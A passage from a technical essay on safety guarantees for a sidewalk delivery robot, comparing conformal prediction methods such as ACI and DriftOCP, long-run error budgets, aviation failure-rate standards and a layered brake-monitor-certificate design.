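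The lower limit makes such a difference because it stops the count from falling far below the upper limit. When a full set prevents an error, the count is lower from then on. With only an upper limit, the count can drift further down, and the algorithm may not have to intervene again for a long time. With two fixed limits, the count stays in a narrow band and repeatedly reaches both limits.

The table gives rough estimates for a perfectly calibrated method with a target of 10 per cent and a limit of five errors from the target.

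| | Full sets in 10,000 steps | Empty sets in 10,000 steps | Full sets in 1,000,000 steps | Empty sets in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower limit | 480 | 50 | 48,000 | 5,300 |
| Upper limit only | 190 | 0 | 2,300 | 0 |

Over a million steps, the robot with only an upper limit has to stop for this reason on about 0.2 per cent of steps, compared with almost 5 per cent for the robot with both limits.

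The upper limit still applies only to the total since the start. After a million calm steps, the count in this example averages about 230 errors below its target. If conditions then change suddenly, the limit allows around 265 errors in a row. ACI with an upper limit on errors has the same problem, and the ceiling on its level solves it.

Gui and colleagues also consider a more lenient standard, under which any coverage of at least 90 per cent counts as correct. An algorithm that always draws a full set meets this standard perfectly, so an engineer can't use it to judge whether the sets are useful. But the standard does show that a lower limit can force needless misses. Suppose the pedestrian stands in the same place at every step. Her position is certain, so a set with at least 90 per cent coverage has to contain her every time. Under a lower limit with an r above 0, the algorithm must still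 miss her on close to a tenth of the steps in the long run.

### Accuracy when the distribution changes

Real environments often fall between i.i.d. data and data chosen by an adversary. Liang and colleagues study data that are independent from step to step but whose distribution changes, either gradually or abruptly at unknown times.

The DriftOCP algorithm divides time into rounds of 3, 9, 27 and more steps. In each round, it uses a fixed threshold calculated from the previous round's scores. After every step, it checks all the recent windows in the current round. If the number of errors in a window of n steps differs from the target by more than σ√n, where σ is a sensitivity parameter, the algorithm treats this as a change in the distribution and restarts with short rounds.

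With N abrupt changes, the cumulative coverage error is at most of order √((N+1)T), up to logarithmic factors. With gradual drift, it is at most of order √T + K^(1/3)T^(2/3), where K is the sum of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances between successive score distributions. Liang and colleagues prove that no algorithm that chooses its threshold from past scores can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

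For a million steps with three abrupt changes, the first rate gives a total coverage error of 2,000, or 0.2 percentage points per step, ignoring constant factors. Gradual drift is harder if it never stops. A drift of one millionth per step gives an average coverage error of about 1 percentage point, which doesn't fall as T grows.

The choice of σ strongly affects how quickly DriftOCP detects a change. The theorem uses σ = 24√(log 4τ), where τ is the step at which the round began. For a round that began around step 10,000 with a target of 10 per cent, DriftOCP would need about 7,500 consecutive errors to detect a change. In their experiments, Liang and colleagues set σ to 4, which requires only 20 errors, but their theorem doesn't cover this choice. With that setting, DriftOCP did about as well as ACI with the best step size chosen in hindsight. That step size differed between the simulated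 environments, so an engineer could hardly have picked it in advance.

The theorem also requires continuous score distributions and a forecasting model trained on separate data. A second version of the algorithm trains its model on the same stream, and its rates are similar if no single training example changes the forecasts much. Neither version has a guarantee against an adversary, because both analyses rely on independent data.

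Gui and colleagues list as an open question how to keep sets informative and accurate under drift while satisfying a constraint on every sequence. Part of the answer seems to follow from their proof. Truncation works with any underlying method, so an engineer could apply it to DriftOCP. A perfectly calibrated method's errors remain independent when the distribution changes, because each has the same probability given the past. The argument that truncation at most doubles the disagreements doesn't depend on the distribution either. With an r below ½, truncated DriftOCP should therefore keep DriftOCP's rates for independent data and satisfy the long-run constraint against an adversary. Neither paper states this result, and it would not shorten the bursts of errors that such a loose constraint allows.

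Accurate coverage at every step doesn't make a set useful. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an algorithm divides the range of outcomes, from 0 to 1, into thousands of thin strips and leaves out the last tenth of each. For any reasonably smooth distribution, the remaining set has almost exactly 90 per cent coverage at every step, although the algorithm has learned nothing. If a robot's monitor drew such strips across the pavement, it would mark a possible pedestrian next to every path. Liang and colleagues exclude such sets from one of their lower bounds by limiting how many separate intervals a set can contain. The delivery robot's monitor avoids the problem because it always draws a single disc.

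### Prediction sets and safety certificates

The results of Gui and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues for i.i.d. data limit only an expected total, unlike a scenario certificate. The expected total can be small even when the set at a particular step is very bad. For example, when truncated split conformal prediction produces an empty set, an error at that step is certain.

Liang and colleagues do prove one result in the form of a certificate. It concerns *full conformal prediction*, which uses the same data to train the model and to set the threshold. With confidence 1−β over m calibration cases, the coverage of the resulting set differs from its target by at most a sum of three terms. One of them is

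25√(log(40/β)/m).

The other two account for the model's sensitivity to single training examples and for changes in the distribution. With a β of one in a million and 1,000 cases, the term above is greater than 3, so the bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 1 percentage point would take about 110 million cases, far more than a holdout test of a fixed set needs.

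A monitor that updates its disc at every step would also need a bound that holds at all steps simultaneously. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) comes closer to this for i.i.d. data. It proves that training-conditional coverage is at least about 1−2α uniformly over time, apart from an error term that shrinks as data accumulate. An α of 0.1 gives about 80 per cent coverage, and 99 per cent coverage would require an α of 0.005.

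These results concern prediction sets rather than violations, and they don't account for the robot's influence on its own data. The robot stops when its prediction set contains every possible outcome, and pedestrians walk differently around it when it is stationary. The scores from that step then come from a different distribution, but truncated split conformal prediction still adds them to its calibration data. The constraint on the long-run error rate still holds, because it holds for every sequence, but the accuracy guarantee for i.i.d. data no longer applies, even if the city and its pedestrians never change.

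## Which guarantee fits which kind of failure

An engineer who can use either guarantee or both still has to decide for which failures a bound on the long-run error rate is enough. Papers on adaptive controllers differ on this.

### Whether a long-run average is enough

Wu and colleagues consider limits on the long-run frequency and severity of violations the "most practical and achievable" assurance for many applications. They describe a proof that a system never breaks its constraint as the gold standard, but note that such proofs often assume an accurate model and a static environment. They also argue that a budget for violations keeps the controller's problem solvable after the system breaks its constraint, so the controller can still limit the damage.

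They are right that nobody can promise safety at every step without assumptions about the environment. But they rely on a recovery policy that satisfies the constraints even under worst-case uncertainty to ensure that an allowed action always exists. If such a policy works from every state the system can reach, the system never has to break its constraints, because it could always use the recovery policy. It could also let the learned controller act whenever the recovery policy would still work afterwards in the worst case. An engineer who has such a policy but settles for a long-run average is giving up some safety for better performance, which may be reasonable, but she can't justify it by saying that nothing safer was achievable.

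Huriot and colleagues claim a weaker guarantee for their method, which they call soft. They point out that a low value from their safety network doesn't make failure inevitable, because the network is approximate and the vehicle may still recover. Early violations make the filter more cautious, and this caution can carry over to later tasks.

This defence works well for warning signs. A pedestrian who steps outside the delivery robot's disc is usually still far from the robot, and the monitor can learn from the error. It doesn't work for a serious collision, because the monitor can learn from that only after the robot has hurt someone.

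On a stricter view, safety requires a bound for each design or for every step. The best argument for this view is that an accident harms a particular person at a particular time, and the robot's later safe steps don't help that person. But a bound for each design also limits only an average risk, taken over situations instead of time. The robot in the earlier example had a V of 1 per cent but a 20 per cent risk in heavy rain. A bound for every step avoids such averages, but it holds only while the environment stays within an assumed limit, such as a maximum walking speed.

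### Failures that can't be undone

Suppose the robot drives into the road at step 10,000 and a lorry destroys it. The robot has committed one violation in 10,000 steps, a rate of 0.01 per cent, which easily meets a target of 1 per cent.

A failure that destroys the robot can happen only once. If the engineer counts the steps after the crash as free of violations, the failure rate over T steps is at most 1/T, so every controller, however unsafe, meets every long-run target for such failures. If she instead counts every step after the crash as a violation, the rate rises towards 100 per cent, and the theorem of Lekeufack and colleagues no longer applies, because a wrecked robot has no safe setting.

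For irreversible failures, the engineer should limit the chance of even one during the robot's working life. If she wants that chance to be at most 1 per cent over a lifetime of 10,000 deliveries, the risk per delivery must be about one in a million, or an average of one in a billion per step.

A long-run average is more suitable if the robot can carry on after a failure and the harm adds up. If each needless stop lasts one second, a rate of 1 per cent adds ten seconds to each delivery on average, and the robot's owner will care little when those seconds occur. Jerky movements and near misses are similar, since each one bothers or frightens somebody and the total is a fair measure of the harm. Timing sometimes matters, though. A robot that stands still for ten minutes in a narrow passage may trap a wheelchair user, and a sudden series of near misses may signal that a collision is likely.

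Whether a failure is recoverable also depends on who suffers it. A delivery robot that knocks over an elderly pedestrian at low speed may continue undamaged, but the pedestrian may break a hip and never fully recover. The engineer should therefore classify failures by the worst harm to anyone involved.

### Steps, deliveries and fleets

To compare guarantees, the engineer has to convert them to the same unit. Suppose, for simplicity, that every error at a step is also a violation. If 1 per cent of steps are errors, the share of deliveries containing a violation ranges from 1 per cent, when the errors fill whole deliveries, to 100 per cent, when they are spread evenly. The table shows this range for several error rates, along with the result for independent errors.

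| Steps in error | Fewest deliveries with a violation | If errors are independent | Most deliveries with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99.996% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 1.0% | 1% |

An engineer who wants at most 1 per cent of deliveries to contain a violation therefore needs a step error rate of 0.001 per cent. ACI is impractical at that target. With a step size of 0.005 and a level that starts at the target, a single error would make the disc cover everything for about 100,000 steps, or 100 deliveries. She could count errors per delivery instead of per step and keep the target at 1 per cent, but the monitor would then update its level only once per delivery.

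Converting a certificate for deliveries into a limit for steps is easier than the reverse. If at most 1 per cent of deliveries contain a violation, the expected share of steps in violation is also at most 1 per cent, because a failed delivery has no more steps than any other. This holds as long as the environment stays the same.

Errors can also cluster within a delivery. An error rate of 1 per cent allows ten errors in a delivery of 1,000 steps. If the robot spends 20 of those steps crossing roads, all ten errors could happen there, and the monitor would be wrong at half of the crossing steps.

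Similarly, if a fleet of 100 robots has a combined violation rate of 1 per cent, one robot with a misaligned camera may fail on every delivery while the other 99 never fail. Running ACI separately on each robot would control its forecast errors, but certifying each robot needs more data. If the engineer draws each test delivery from a random robot, V is the average risk across the fleet. A separate holdout test for each robot would require 1,375 clean deliveries per robot, or 137,500 in all, for an ε of 0.01 and a β of one in a million. Checking a sample of robots for faults takes less work, but if she inspects 100 robots from a large production run and finds no faults, she can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that at most 3 per cent of the robots are faulty.

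### Average risk and specific risk in aviation

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, bases the acceptable rate of a failure on how severe its consequences are.

| Consequences of the failure | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor, such as some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major, possibly including injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
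| Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, with two or more deaths | About 1 in a billion |

If each of the robot's steps lasts one second, a V of 1 per cent per delivery means about 0.036 failed deliveries per hour, which is 36 times the acceptable rate for a minor failure on an aircraft.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. It later assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the resulting rate of one per 10 million flight hours equally among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each.

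IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, also sets its targets as averages. At its strictest level, a safety function in continuous use must average fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

The FAA defines the average probability as the expected number of failures over the lives of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. Like the combined rate for the robot fleet, this average can be low even when a few flights are very dangerous. The guidance therefore adds several requirements. Normally, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

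For failures that can happen only in one phase of flight, the FAA also requires dividing the probability per flight by one hour, rather than by the length of the flight. Suppose a failure that can happen only during landing has a probability of five in a billion per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, this would be one in 2 billion per hour, which is acceptable. Under the FAA's rule, it is five in a billion per hour, which is five times the limit. The delivery robot's engineer could similarly set a separate limit for road crossings.

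*Specific risk* is the risk on a particular flight, given the aircraft's actual condition. It can be high if a component has failed without anyone noticing. The guidance accompanying the FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets two limits for catastrophic accidents that require one hidden failure and one further failure. The probability that the hidden failure is present may be at most 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the remaining risk (called residual risk) may be at most about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

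In one of the FAA's worked examples, a hidden failure is present with probability 1 in 100,000, and a second failure occurs twice per 100,000 flight hours. The probability of both on a 2.5-hour flight is 1 in 2 billion, so the average risk is acceptable. The FAA still rejects this combination because an aircraft with the hidden failure would fly with twice the permitted residual risk.

ACI has no such second limit. During a burst of 203 errors, the specific risk is extremely high even though the average stays close to its target. A ceiling on ACI's level partly compensates by limiting the errors in every window.

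The guidance also treats weather more strictly than a scenario certificate does. If an aircraft is designed for certain conditions, such as poor visibility, the manufacturer should usually assume it will encounter them. By this standard, the robot in the heavy-rain example has a risk of 20 per cent, not 1 per cent. But aviation's figures don't account for an adversary either, because the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider.

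### Why tests can't certify very rare failures

Testing alone can't establish rates as low as one in a billion. For an ε of one in a billion and a β of one in a million, the engineer needs about 14 billion deliveries without a violation, even if her design has only one decision variable. With ten variables, she needs about 33 billion. Accepting lower confidence helps little, since a β of 5 per cent would still require 3 billion deliveries for one variable.

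At 1,000 seconds per delivery, one robot would need about 440,000 years to make 14 billion deliveries. A fleet of 10,000 robots working day and night would need about 44 years, and the streets would almost certainly change in that time.

A simulator could run that many deliveries, but the total variation distance between simulated and real deliveries adds to the bound. Even if this distance is only one in a million, the bound on real failures is about 1,000 times too high.

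The long-run guarantee is no more useful at this scale. With a target error rate of one in a billion, a single error would make ACI's disc cover everything for about a billion steps, so the robot would stand still for 32 years.

Aircraft manufacturers calculate such low failure probabilities. If a hidden failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and a second, independent failure occurs once per million flight hours, the chance of both is one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers can estimate each of the two numbers from far less data than they would need to measure the combination directly.

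This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA treats any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, which would probably not be possible for two neural networks trained on the same data. If that data included no pedestrians with large umbrellas, both networks might fail to detect one. A network's mistakes are also more like design errors than failures of worn-out parts, so there is no component failure rate to use in the calculation. For design errors in complex systems, which may be impossible to test exhaustively, the FAA's guidance relies on systematic checks of the requirements, design and implementation.

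### A layered design for the delivery robot

Lindemann and colleagues recommend verifying a system both before deployment (offline) and while it runs (online). For the delivery robot, the engineer could combine a proof about its brakes, an adaptive monitor and a certificate that lapses under stated conditions.

**The brakes.** The backup controller includes a simple braking circuit that checks the distance to the nearest person ten times a second. Let v be the highest speed the robot can reach before the next check, and w the highest speed at which anyone moves, both in metres per second. The circuit takes up to 0.1 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second. To stop before anyone comes within half a metre, the robot must start braking when the nearest person is still at least

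0.5 + (0.1v + v²/3) + w(0.1 + v/1.5)

metres away. The first bracket is the distance the robot covers before it stops, and the last term is how far the person can move in that time.

| Robot's speed | Distance if nobody exceeds 2 m/s | Distance if nobody exceeds 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.8 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.5 m | 4.8 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 3.6 m | 6.9 m |

The circuit brakes whenever someone is closer than this distance, whatever the learned controller commands. A person can still walk up to a stationary robot, but the robot will not be moving when she is within half a metre. The drawback is that the robot has to move very slowly on a busy pavement.

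The engineer chooses the limit of 2 metres per second, which covers walking but not running. The brakes must also work, and a brake failure could stay hidden until the robot needs to stop. If the brakes fail on one delivery in 10,000, the aviation limit of 1 in 1,000 for hidden failures would require a brake test at least every ten deliveries.

Hard braking is unpleasant for everyone nearby, so the adaptive monitor uses its disc to predict whether someone will enter the braking distance during the next step. If so, the backup controller takes over early and slows the robot gently. A forecast error may now cause a sudden stop, but not a collision, as long as the assumptions about the brakes hold. The robot can recover from a sudden stop, so a target error rate of 1 per cent is reasonable.

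The certificate applies to one fixed design, but if the monitor carries its level and past scores from one delivery to the next, the robot behaves differently each time and its V changes. The engineer can avoid this by resetting both to the same values before every delivery. The robot then follows the same rule each time, including how it adapts during a delivery. If the level starts at 0.01, the monitor makes at most 13 errors per delivery on any sequence of data. However, resetting discards what the monitor learned on earlier deliveries.

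Under the certificate, if the brakes and the distance sensor work, the robot can come too close to someone while moving only if that person is faster than 2 metres per second. The engineer can use this to reduce the number of tests. She first runs 1,375 ordinary deliveries, and no fast runner or cyclist enters the braking distance. With a β of one in a million, such encounters happen on at most 1 per cent of deliveries. She then stages 1,375 such encounters and sees no collision, so at most 1 per cent of encounters end in one. Finally, 1,375 crash tests with dummies produce no serious injury.

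Multiplying the three bounds gives a risk of serious injury of at most one in a million per delivery, with a total β of three in a million. That injury risk is about what she needs for a lifetime risk of 1 per cent over 10,000 deliveries. Testing it directly would require about 14 million deliveries without a serious injury, instead of 4,125 tests.

The multiplication doesn't require the events to be independent, because the second and third bounds apply to cases in which the previous event has already happened. But the staged encounters and crash tests must have the same distributions as the real events. This is hard to ensure, since her ordinary deliveries contained no encounters that she could copy. Rain, for example, may make people run and weaken the brakes, so encounters staged on dry days would underestimate the risk.

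The engineer should write down in advance what ends the certificate, such as a retrained controller, a move to another city, a new traffic rule or an expiry date. For modified aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis.

She also needs an alarm for unannounced changes. Counting the deliveries on which a fast runner or cyclist enters the braking distance is better than tracking the monitor's error rate, because ACI keeps that rate close to its target even when conditions change. Suppose the certificate lapses if this happens on at least eight deliveries in a block of 100. If the true rate is 1 per cent and deliveries are independent, the chance of a false alarm is less than one in 100,000 per block. If the rate rises to 10 per cent, the alarm goes off in 79 per cent of blocks. But it would almost always miss a rise to 2 per cent,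 which doubles the risk.

When the certificate lapses, the robot could limit its speed to 0.5 metres per second and start braking at 2.8 metres. The proof about its brakes would then hold for anyone moving at up to 5 metres per second, which includes most runners and slow cyclists. The robot could keep working within these limits while the engineer collects new data.

The table shows which guarantees remain when an assumption fails, before the robot slows down.

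| What goes wrong | Proof about the brakes | Certificate | Limit of 13 errors per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test deliveries were an unlucky sample | Holds | May be wrong | Holds |
| The engineer retrains the learned controller | Holds | Lapses | Holds |
| People move differently but stay below 2 m/s | Holds | Lapses | Holds |
| Many cyclists start using the pavement | Fails | Lapses | Holds |
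| The brakes fail | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The sensor misses some pedestrians | Fails | Fails | Covers only pedestrians the sensor detects |

If cyclists arrive or the brakes fail, only the limit on forecast errors still holds. That limit doesn't prevent collisions, so the robot then depends on the alarm and the brake tests.

A sensor that misses pedestrians is more dangerous, because it undermines all three guarantees and may keep the alarm from going off. By the FAA's standard, this is a single failure that could have serious consequences, so the robot needs a second way to detect people that doesn't share the first sensor's weaknesses. For example, if the main sensor is a camera, the braking circuit could use radar.
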